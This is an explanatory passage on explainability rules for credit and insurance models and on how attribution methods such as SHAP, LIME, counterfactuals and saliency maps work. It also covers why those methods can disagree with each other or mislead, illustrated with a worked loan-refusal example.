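Supervisors of banks and insurers care less about any single decision than about evidence that a firm's models are sound and that somebody competent has challenged them. In a 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidance on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. They found that only a couple of these documents mention explainability explicitly. In most, it is implicit in other duties, which are hard to carry out with a model nobody can follow. Boards and senior managers have to understand models well enough to challenge them, developers must document a model's logic and limits, and validators judge whether it is conceptually sound. Under the US guidance they reviewed, which dates from 2011 and which the Federal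 Reserve replaced in 2026 (as SR 26-2), business staff were also supposed to be able to question a model's assumptions when its output didn't make sense.

Many of these rules also become stricter as a model's risk rises, and a lack of explainability can itself raise the risk rating. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that explainability therefore becomes more relevant for the models that lack it. Supervisors disagree about models that firms buy. Japan's supervisor accepts that a firm may have to validate such a model using the best information available, while the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a purchased model unfit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it.

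Insurance supervisors have been more explicit. In a 2025 paper summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors says insurers should meaningfully explain the outcomes of their AI systems, especially where these affect customers or the insurer's solvency. An insurer could use only simple models, or use complex ones only to challenge and refine traditional ones. If a highly complex system can't be explained as well as desired, the insurer should consider other controls, such as human oversight, and document them.

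Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let firms use some complex models that don't fully meet explainability standards. The model would have to perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones and fall short of the standard only to a limited degree. The firm would also have to accept safeguards, which could include frequent tests of whether outputs stay stable, continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight, and automatic "circuit breakers" that halt the model in extreme conditions. For high-impact uses, the firm would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly if flaws emerged. Models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold would face tighter limits. Supervisors might allow them only for certain kinds of exposure, or set a stricter minimum for the capital figure they produce.

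The argument for this proposal is that banning a clearly better model also does harm, such as worse lending decisions and poorer risk management. But the condition that a model fall only a little short of the standard will be hard to apply. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that there is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete, so a bank and its supervisor could easily disagree about the size of the shortfall. A waiver would also not release a US lender from its duty to give refused applicants specific and accurate reasons, because ECOA has no exception for models that perform well. The proposal is Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' own view and does not bind any supervisor.

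### Reasons, procedure, reviewability and soundness

| Rule | Who is it for? | What must they get? | What may they still not know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | The refused applicant | The principal reasons | What would have led to approval |
| GDPR | The person affected by a fully automated decision | The procedure and principles applied to their data | Whether the explanation is true |
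| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | How the system works in other cases |
| FDA test | The clinician | A basis for the recommendation that they can review | Whether the data about this patient are right |
| Supervisors' guidance | Managers, validators and supervisors | Evidence that the model is sound | Why it refused one particular person |

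A lender could comply with the credit rules without any employee understanding the model. Software can pick the principal reasons, print the letter and calculate what would have changed the result. The validators may have good evidence that the model is sound, while the loan officer who answers the applicant's call doesn't know that debt and late payments interact in the model.

Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to the abilities that make up understanding, since it covers noticing abnormal behaviour, knowing a system's limits and deciding not to use it. But it mainly requires the provider to make oversight possible. It sets no test of whether a particular loan officer would notice that the late payments on file belong to someone else with the same name.

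## How are explanations of a single decision produced?

A US lender that refuses a loan has to give its principal reasons, so it needs to find out which features counted most against the applicant. If nobody can read the model directly, the lender can divide the applicant's score among the features, fit a simpler model that imitates the original for similar applicants, or search for a change that would have led to approval. All three methods compare the applicant with real or hypothetical people who differ in some way, and somebody has to choose those people.

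### Dividing the score

SHAP is a family of methods that give each feature a share of a prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on a rule from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley had devised in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members. With features in place of members, feature i's share is:

φᵢ = the sum, over every set S of the other features, of w(S) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

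where w(S) = |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!

- M is the number of features, and |S| is the number of features in the set S.
- v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's real values and all the others have substitute values.
- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in the output when feature i gets its real value too.
- w(S) is a weight. If the real values go in one at a time in random order, w(S) is the probability that exactly the features in S go in before feature i. (The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every smaller whole number, so 3! is 6, and 0! counts as 1.)

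A feature's share is its average effect over all the orders in which the features could be added. For the refused loan applicant, there are only two orders. The substitute values come from an applicant with neither problem, whose chance of default is 0.10, which leaves a gap of 0.24 to divide between the features.

| Order | High debt adds | Late payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.08 | 0.16 |
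| Late payments first | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The shares add up to 0.24. Each feature gets the effect it has alone, plus half of the extra 0.10 that comes from the combination. If the effects added up without this extra amount, each feature would have the same effect in either order, and averaging would be unnecessary. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) arrived at the same calculation for two features in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, while looking for a way to explain credit refusals at the US bank Wells Fargo.

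Lundberg and Lee defend this rule by arguing that no other way of adding up shares has the same three properties. The shares sum to the prediction, a feature missing from the case gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. The last property is easy to violate. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives the example of a model that puts a patient's risk at 80 if they have both a fever and a cough, and at zero otherwise. The average risk is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, an older method that uses only one order gives the cough 40 of the 60 points above the average. If the model then adds 10 points for anyone with a cough, the cough matters more, but the older method lowers its share to 25, while its Shapley share rises from 30 to 35.

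Lundberg and colleagues also asked 34 people recruited online to divide the original 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an even split. This suggests that the rule matches people's intuitions in a simple case, but it is still a convention, because nothing in the loan model makes half of the extra 0.10 belong to the debt. Lenders that want to see the interaction can use a variant that reports it separately. For this applicant, it would give 0.08 for debt, 0.06 for late payments and 0.10 for the two together.

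### Compared with whom?

An applicant with neither problem is only one possible reference. The mathematics works with any reference, but lenders commonly choose an applicant near the top of the approved range on every feature, according to Nair and colleagues. SHAP normally uses the average prediction instead.

Suppose 60 out of every 100 applicants have neither problem, 15 have only high debt, 10 have only late payments and 15 have both. The average prediction is then 0.154. To calculate the score without information on late payments, the software has to average over people with and without them. It can use the share of late payers among all applicants (25 in 100) or among applicants who, like this one, have high debt (15 in 30). The same choice arises when it leaves out debt.

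| Reference | High debt | Late payments | Leading reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant with neither problem | 0.13 | 0.11 | Debt |
| An approved applicant with high debt only | 0 | 0.16 | Late payments |
| An approved applicant with late payments only | 0.18 | 0 | Debt |
| The average, using shares among all applicants | 0.096 | 0.090 | Debt |
| The average, using shares among similar applicants | 0.089 | 0.097 | Late payments |

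The last two rows use the same model, applicant and comparison group. The leading reason changes only because high debt and late payments tend to occur together. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, notes that the two ways of averaging give the same result only when the features are independent.

Using shares among all applicants can require running the model on combinations of features that hardly exist. Using shares among similar applicants can attribute part of the decision to a feature the model doesn't use. If the loan model did not use debt, the explanation would still include it, because people with high debt are more likely to have paid late. A US lender would then risk giving debt as a reason when it never scored debt, which the credit rules forbid.

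Some lenders may make this choice without noticing. In the most common SHAP software for models built from decision trees, the result depends on whether the user supplies comparison records, as *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) points out. Without them, the software fills in missing features using counts of training records stored in the trees. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, say that most people use this version because it is fast, even though it can give different explanations for two trees that make identical predictions.

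The law doesn't prescribe a single reference either. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on refusal notices, a lender may compare each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants, or use any other method that gives similar results. In the loan example, the people who only just passed have high debt and a score of 0.18. Compared with them, the applicant's debt contributes nothing. With two features, the lender would probably list both anyway, but with hundreds, the choice of reference can determine which ones appear in the letter.

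Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same effect in a larger simulation. One applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of their available credit. When the researchers compared this applicant with a broad sample of people who had only just passed, the missed payments were the leading reason. They then compared the applicant with people who had also only just passed but had a more similar payment history. These people used 27% of their available credit on average, and the applicant's credit use became the leading reason.

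The lender also has to choose a scale for dividing the gap. Nair and colleagues prefer log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of repayment, because developers usually fit credit models on that scale. In the loan example, using log odds changes debt's share of the gap only from 54% to 55%.

### Keeping the calculation affordable

The loan calculation needs four predictions, one for each row of the table. Every extra feature doubles the number, because each existing set can either include it or leave it out. With 20 features the software needs about a million predictions, which Nair and colleagues still consider manageable. With 100 features the number has 31 digits. If the lender averages over 50 reference applicants, the software has to repeat the calculation for each one.

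*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) observes that exact calculation is generally feasible only if the model has some structure that an algorithm can exploit. For other models, the software can draw a few thousand random orders and average over them. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP needs less computation. It runs the model on a sample of feature sets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results, with weights chosen so that the coefficients would equal the Shapley values if every feature set were included. Because the coefficients from a sample are estimates, two runs for the same applicant can give slightly different shares, which matters when two features are nearly tied.

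Many credit models consist of decision trees. Each tree is a flow chart of questions about the applicant that ends in a number, and the model adds up the numbers from all its trees. A feature's Shapley value for the model is the sum of its Shapley values for the trees, so software can deal with one tree at a time. Lundberg and colleagues' Tree SHAP goes down each tree and tracks the proportion of all feature sets that would lead to each end point, so it doesn't have to go through the sets one by one. Its computing time is proportional to T × L × D² instead of T × L × 2^M, where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of end points in a tree, D the greatest number of questions in a row, and M the number of features. Tree SHAP explained a prediction in 0.08 seconds for a model with 100 features and 1,000 trees, each ten questions deep.

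Wettenstein and colleagues have since made this up to ten times faster on ordinary processors and merged their code into XGBoost, a popular program for building such models. A lender with a tree model therefore needs almost no computing time to produce an attribution for every applicant, but it still has to choose a reference.

### Imitating the model nearby

LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour around that case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure, which has five steps:

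1. Describe the case in parts that can be on or off, such as the words in a document, patches of an image or, for the loan, high debt and late payments.
2. Create variants of the case by switching off parts at random.
3. Run the model on every variant and record its output.
4. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the closer the variant is to the real case.
5. Fit a simple model to the outputs, usually one that just adds up the effects of a few parts. Those effects are the explanation.

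In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises:

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the model to be explained and z is a variant. The squared term measures how far g's output is from f's on that variant. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, for instance by ruling out explanations with more than ten parts. The weight π(z) is exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance between the variant and the real case, and σ is a width the user sets. A small σ gives almost no weight to any but the closest variants.

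The loan example shows how much the width matters. Suppose LIME tries each row of the table once and halves a variant's weight for each problem it switches off. The best simple model gives about 0.147 to debt and 0.127 to late payments. These add up to about 0.27, more than the real gap of 0.24, and the model predicts 0.056 for an applicant with neither problem instead of 0.10. With equal weights, LIME would give 0.13 and 0.11, the same as the Shapley shares. With a very small width, it would give nearly 0.18 and 0.16, the effects of removing each problem separately from the refused application. All three results are reasonable descriptions of the same four rows. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for leaving such settings to rules of thumb, and their Kernel SHAP is a version of LIME with fixed weights.

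Users also decide what counts as a part, how many variants to try, how to measure distance and how many parts the explanation may contain. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the wrong choice of parts can make some explanations impossible. For example, no set of image patches can show that a model classes every sepia-toned photo as retro. The researchers also warn that there may be no faithful simple model if the original is highly non-linear even close to the case, though the software can report how well the simple model fits.

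Nair and colleagues object more specifically that, in credit, a refused applicant may be very different from anyone the lender would approve, so a model that fits well near the applicant gives the lender little information about the cases in between.

LIME can still be very useful to engineers. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts it hadn't seen. For one post, LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. An engineer doesn't need exact weights to see that this program would fail on other text.

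### Searching for a change

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people such statements about automated decisions. In their example, a lender tells someone with an income of £30,000 that they would have got the loan with £45,000. Ideally, the statement describes the smallest change that leads to the better outcome. For the refused applicant x, software would look for an altered applicant x′ as follows:

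minimise the distance between x and x′, such that f(x′) < 0.20 and x′ is a change the applicant could make

Fixing either problem brings the applicant's score below the 0.20 cut-off, but someone who had seen only the attributions would probably conclude that the applicant must fix both. Subtracting the debt's 0.13 from 0.34 leaves 0.21, and subtracting the late payments' 0.11 leaves 0.23, both above the cut-off. These results are too high because fixing either problem removes the whole interaction between them, while the attributions assign only half of it to each.

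The "smallest" change has no obvious meaning when features have different units. A program that compares paying off £2,000 with spending another year in a job needs an exchange rate between them, which somebody has to set. Wachter and colleagues don't recommend a particular measure of distance. They think it will often be more helpful to give people several different counterfactuals, so that each person can choose one that suits them.

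Some changes are also impossible. In the loan example, both solutions change a single feature, so a program that only counts changes ranks them equally. Nair and colleagues suggest searching only among the features an applicant can realistically change, which here leaves debt. But what is realistic varies from person to person. An applicant with savings can pay off a debt in an afternoon, while someone who borrowed to cover medical bills may need years.

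Features can also depend on one another. Credit utilisation is a customer's card balance divided by their limit, so a program that lowers the utilisation without changing the balance or the limit describes a customer who can't exist. Wachter and colleagues similarly note that a person's income may be able to rise only if they also change career.

Odd advice may come from the model itself. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, some applicants with short credit histories would lower their predicted risk by using more of their credit limit. They built this in deliberately, but a model could learn something similar from real data. A program that searches for the smallest change might then recommend that a refused applicant borrow more. Nair and colleagues argue that lenders should constrain their models to prevent this, for example by requiring that predicted risk never falls as missed payments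 increase.

They also object to models whose scores jump, such as tree models. If the loan model counts any debt above £10,000 as high, an applicant who owes £10,001 could get the loan by repaying £1. The counterfactual would be true, but the applicant might reasonably ask why £1 should matter.

A counterfactual, like any explanation of the model, does not show cause and effect in the world. Paying off the debt would get this applicant approved even if it did not make them more likely to repay.

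### Heat maps and global summaries

For medical images, software usually presents attributions as a heat map, which colours the parts of a scan according to their effect on the model's output. Sarpong and Commey describe several ways to calculate one. The simplest, called occlusion, is to cover a small patch of the image, run the model again, record how far the score falls, and repeat this across the whole image. If covering one corner of a lung lowers the score for pneumonia from 0.90 to 0.50, that corner gets an attribution of 0.40. Someone has to choose whether to cover each patch with grey, a blur or artificial tissue, which is the same problem as choosing a reference for the loan.

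Another approach, saliency, calculates for each pixel how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This is fast, but it can miss important pixels. If the signs of disease are so clear that the score has levelled off near its maximum, a slight change in any one pixel hardly affects it.

Grad-CAM uses the internal maps that an image network computes, each of which responds to some kind of pattern. It takes the maps from a late layer, weights each one by how strongly the score depends on it, adds them up and stretches the result to the size of the scan. Because the internal maps are coarse, Grad-CAM can highlight a region but not an exact outline. It also sets negative values to zero, so a doctor can't see which areas counted against the diagnosis. No heat map shows what the model found in a region, so a bright spot on the chest could mean that the network responded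 to a shadow on the lung or to a tube that doctors had already inserted.

All of these explanations are local. The partial dependence plot is one of the most common global summaries. To draw one for debt, the software sets every applicant's debt to the same value, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. With the 100 applicants above, the average prediction is 0.115 if everyone has low debt and 0.22 if everyone has high debt. The plot would show that high debt adds 0.105, but it actually adds either 0.08 or 0.18, depending on the applicant. Nair and colleagues deal with this by drawing separate curves for different values of a second feature. If the curves aren't parallel, the two features interact.

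A feature can also be important overall but secondary in a particular case. Nair and colleagues built a neural network to predict default among credit card applicants, using simulated records of 50,000 customers with ten features. The age of the customer's credit history was by far the most important feature overall. But for one applicant, whose chance of default was 0.858, overdue payments accounted for most of the gap. A lender that listed the model's most important features overall in every letter would have given this applicant the wrong main reason.

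### From numbers to printed reasons

Turning an attribution into a notice starts with ranking the features and setting aside those that helped the applicant. Nair and colleagues' applicant shows why a simple ranking isn't enough. Their reference was an imaginary customer at the 75th percentile for each feature, with a chance of default of 0.016. These are the largest shares of the gap in log odds, first for single features and then for groups:

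| Single feature | Share | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts 30 days late in the last 12 months | 31.3% | Overdue payments | 75.7% |
| Total amount overdue | 28.9% | Age of credit history | 30.2% |
| Age of credit history | 26.5% | Balances | −5.5% |
| Accounts 60 days late in the last 6 months | 16.6% | Credit utilisation | −0.3% |

A letter that listed the top four features would mention overdue payments three times. In other cases, splitting one problem among several features could push it too far down the ranking to appear in the letter. Nair and colleagues therefore group closely related features and recalculate the shares, treating each group as a single unit. Adding up the old shares would give a slightly different answer, 76.8% for overdue payments. Grouping raises the share for credit history from 26.5% to 30.2%, although the model and the applicant are the same.

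Somebody has to decide which features belong together. Sudjianto and Burakov group card balance, credit limit and utilisation because any two of them determine the third. But a group broad enough to calculate properly may be too vague to give as a reason. If this group is the leading reason for a decision, the lender still doesn't know whether to write that the balance was too high or the limit too low.

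The lender then has to decide how many reasons to give. The CFPB advises in its commentary that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, but it also forbids leaving out any principal reason, and it doesn't define "principal" numerically. For another of Nair and colleagues' applicants, the age of their credit history accounts for 59% of the gap, recent credit inquiries for 36%, and balances for 4%, so two reasons are clearly enough. If ten groups each accounted for about a tenth of the gap, the lender would have to choose a cutoff, and a slightly different reference could change which reasons fell above it.

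Last, the lender puts each reason into words. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample letters with standard phrases, and many lenders will want to map each feature or group to one of them. For the refused loan applicant, "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" fits the late payments if they were to other lenders. The nearest phrase for the debt is "Excessive obligations in relation to income", but the model doesn't use income, so this reason would be false even though the attribution behind it was correct. The lender has to tick "Other" and write something like "amount of debt".

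The standard phrases can't express that the two problems together raised the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. The letter also leaves out the shares, so the applicant can't see that one reason accounts for 59% of the gap and another for 36%.

The checklist in *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, includes telling staff and the people affected that these tools don't give a full picture of an opaque model. The CFPB's sample letters contain no such warning. Its credit scoring letter introduces its list of reasons with "The reasons you did not score well compared with other applicants were", without specifying which other applicants the lender meant.

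## Do explanations describe what the model did?

The lender can truthfully give either high debt or late payments as the main reason for refusing the applicant. Debt is the main reason if the lender compares the applicant with someone who has neither problem. If the comparison is instead with an approved person who has high debt but pays on time, debt's share falls from 0.13 to 0 and late payments become the main reason, although the model and the decision haven't changed.

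### One refusal, several questions

Both sets of shares are correct, but they explain different things. The comparison with a clean record explains why this applicant's risk is so high. The comparison with an approved applicant who has high debt explains why the lender refused this person when it lends to others who owe just as much. Debt can't account for the different decisions, because both applicants have high debt. A loan officer who sees only "main reason: late payments" can't tell which comparison the software used.

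No reference applicant is an obvious starting point for an explanation. *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (2018) considers three possible references for a neural network that rates credit applicants: a borderline applicant, the average applicant, and someone with no credit history. The network gave the average applicant a 59% chance of being high-risk and the one with no credit history almost 100%, so an explanation that starts from either of them starts from someone the network already rates as probably high-risk. The borderline applicant is neutral for the network but has no particular meaning in lending. A lender could also pick a reference close to each refused applicant, but Nair and colleagues warn that the reference would then differ from person to person, which may be hard to explain to customers.

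Correlated features cause a related difficulty, because the two ways of filling in a missing feature also measure different things. Using all applicants shows how the model's output responds to the feature, which is closer to what the model did. Using only similar applicants shows how much the feature would help someone guess the output, including what high debt suggests about payment habits. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate shares can fail even for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and proposes giving shares to groups instead.

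### Heat maps of a scrambled network

If an explanation depends on what a model has learned, it should change when the model loses that learning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on a network that recognises objects in photos. They replaced its learned weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back until no learned weights remained. At each step they recalculated the heat maps for the same photos and measured their similarity to the originals. They did the same with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

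Saliency and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant of saliency that discards negative signals on their way back through the network, produced almost the same maps throughout, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Both methods still outlined a bird when the network could no longer recognize one.

Integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave a mixed result. Once the top layers were random, the map no longer distinguished pixels that counted for the answer from pixels that counted against it. With the two kinds of pixel given opposite signs, the map's correlation with the original dropped to about zero. But the bird's outline was still visible, so anyone judging the map by eye could have missed the change.

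In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit. The equivalent in a hospital would be a heat map that looked the same whether the model was trained on real diagnoses of CT scans or randomly assigned ones. Such a map could not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses. Adebayo and colleagues also found that the failing maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model.

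Later researchers refined these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that methods which leave the network's gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP, produce different maps when the weights are randomized. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. The original photos may have been too easy, since a map that follows edges will look right if there is only one object. The test can also only rule methods out, because a heat map can depend on the model's weights and still be inaccurate.

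### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all accepted that the numbers from different methods aren't comparable, but they expected the methods to agree on the top features, their order, and whether each one counted for or against the applicant. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

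Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement between six methods on four datasets. For each pair of methods, they calculated how many of the top features they shared and how many were in the same position. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features, than on a dataset of criminal risk scores with seven features. They also disagreed at least as much about neural networks as about logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Disagreement was much greater on news text, where most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. On images, the results depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions, ranked them very similarly (a correlation of 0.90), while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had almost no correlation (0.001).

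They also asked 25 people, about half of them academics, to choose between conflicting explanations. People often picked a method because of its theory or how recent it was, or because the explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had faced such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, combines the first two groups, a total of 12 people.

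Two explanations can disagree without either being false. Both could even be right about the bankruptcy, because one bankruptcy raises an applicant's risk compared with someone who has none and lowers it compared with someone who has two. Explanations can also differ because gradient methods measure how the output reacts to a small change in a feature, while SHAP measures how far the feature moved the output from a reference. But a lender can't put all of this in a letter, so it has to choose which explanation to give.

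More recent work on credit data suggests that methods agree more on which features matter than on how to rank them. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports that three versions of SHAP gave the same top ten features on German Credit, while only six of these were in LIME's top ten. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but LIME's top feature, home ownership, ranked eleventh for SHAP. Both comparisons concern rankings over many applicants, so they show little about any one letter.

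Results can also vary within a single method. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compares SHAP rankings across different models of credit card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest features kept similar ranks, but the ranks of those in the middle varied a lot. The first reason in a lender's letter may therefore be more reliable than the fourth.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. A lender would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often. But agreement wouldn't show that the explanations are true, since two methods can agree because they share an unsuitable reference.

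### What a share can't predict

Suppose the refused applicant asks whether paying off £1,000 of debt would lower their score. Knowing that debt had a large share in the explanation isn't enough to answer this, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022).

Imagine two models that use only the amount of debt. The applicant owes £12,000 and the reference owes nothing.

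| Debt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| £10,000 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| £11,000 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| £12,000 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Any method whose shares add up to the gap must assign debt a share of 0.24 in both models, so nobody can tell from that share which model the lender has. But repaying £1,000 lowers the score to 0.32 in model A and raises it to 0.36 in model B.

The theorem covers all methods with two properties. They must be complete, meaning that the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the reference. They must also be linear: if the model simply adds up separate effects, each feature gets the share it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Now suppose someone uses a feature's share to decide between two accounts of how the model behaves near the applicant, for example that its output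 rises or falls with debt. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for any such decision rule:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the chance that the rule accepts the first account when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that it accepts the second when the second is true. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so the rule can't guarantee better results than guessing.

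The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can take a range of values around the applicant's and the reference includes values outside the small range in question. The second is that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and vary freely elsewhere, as neural networks of a reasonable size usually are. The proof then works like the table. For any behaviour near the applicant and any share, there is a model that behaves that way near the applicant and varies farther away in a way that produces that share.

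This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for a typical credit model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit approvals. For 20 cases per network, they tested whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and whether they could identify the features to which the output was most sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

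Under the theorem, the 0.24 is still the correct difference between the applicant and the reference in both models. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where all these methods recover the model's behaviour. A lender can also rule out model B by requiring that predicted risk never falls as debt rises, but the lender then knows the direction of debt's effect without any attribution.

The most direct remedy is to run the model again. The lender needs only one extra prediction to find out how repaying £1,000 would affect the result. Broader questions need more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it would take about 20,000 to check whether a model reacts to small changes in ten pixels, where a watermark might appear on an X-ray, even assuming its output can't change too abruptly. US lenders don't have to say in their notices whether repaying debt would help, but someone who reads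 "amount of debt" in a refusal letter will naturally assume that it would.

### Testing an explanation by changing the input

Testers also usually check an attribution by running the model again, replacing the features with the largest shares and measuring how far the output falls. In the loan example, changing high debt to low lowers the score by 0.18, and removing the late payments lowers it by 0.16, which supports naming debt first. But the result depends on the reference applicant who supplies the replacement values, so the test can't independently check the choice of reference. If the values come from an approved applicant who has high debt and pays on time, replacing the debt changes nothing, and late payments come first.

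Researchers call this a deletion test, and the choice of replacement affects its results for images as well. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) used it to rank more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 photos. The ranking changed when they replaced the important pixels with a different colour, noise or shuffled patches. They proved that this can happen even with a linear model, where integrated gradients is among the best methods if the replacement is zero, while saliency is among the best if the tester adds random noise.

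Picard and colleagues trace much of the problem to a trade-off between removing information and keeping the image similar to the network's training images. If the altered image is too unusual, the output might fall for that reason alone. None of the common replacements they tested did both. The reverse test, which starts from a blank image and puts the important pixels back, gave steadier rankings, but methods earned 80% of their score while the images were still highly unrealistic.

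Other tests are too easy to pass. Sarpong and Commey note that some researchers measure faithfulness by checking whether the shares add up to the gap, which complete methods pass automatically. Giving debt 0.01 and late payments 0.23 would also pass, because the total is the same.

A benchmark with known answers avoids the need for a replacement. In *AGOP-IxG* (2026), Katakam, who works at the credit company Credit Karma, generated datasets with 20 features, only five or six of which affected the outcome. Katakam trained neural networks on them and compared each explanation method's ranking of the features with the correct one, where a correlation of 1 would be perfect.

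| Method | When effects add up | When features interact |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Katakam's own method | 0.71 | 0.53 |

LIME fits a simple additive model, so, as expected, it did well on simple additive data and poorly on data with interactions. With interactions, SHAP gave half of its total attribution to features that had no effect on the outcome. Some of that attribution may have been faithful to the networks, which had memorised the random errors in their training data and so may really have used some of those features. It would still have been scored as wrong, because the correct answers came from the formula behind the data. Katakam also defined the correct answer in a way that resembles the new method's own calculation.

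With real data, nobody knows the correct explanation, so Katakam used an indirect test on records of 30,000 credit card customers. It replaced the features each method ranked highest with their average values, retrained the network and measured how much accuracy fell. Five methods scored almost the same, between 0.374 and 0.383. Katakam concludes that they all find comparably important features. The reason may also be that the features overlap so much that a retrained network doesn't need any particular few. Either way, the test uses average rankings and a retrained network, so it can't show whether the original network refused a particular customer because of their debt.

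Lenders probably can't rely on benchmarks from other people's data either. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and a method that removes one feature at a time on 32 datasets. Explanation quality depended mainly on the dataset and was not always related to whether the models' predictions were correct. A lender can at least run its explanation software twice on the same applicant to see whether the explanation changes. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), repeated runs of LIME varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as repeated runs of SHAP.

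### Explanations in a dispute

Engineers looking for a fault can compare explanations from several methods and sets of reference data, but a refused applicant gets one explanation, from the organisation that refused them. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this difference is decisive. A lender that expects a complaint has a reason to choose the explanation that is hardest to contest. It can change the method, its settings, the reference data or the model itself, and each choice will look reasonable. An outside examiner can rule out absurd explanations but has no standard for deciding which of the rest is correct.

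In their experiments on German Credit, each applicant had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated for one model also worked for another model that had made the same decision. On diabetes data, two models agreed on 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could be quite different even for a patient they agreed on. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of one trained on random labels.

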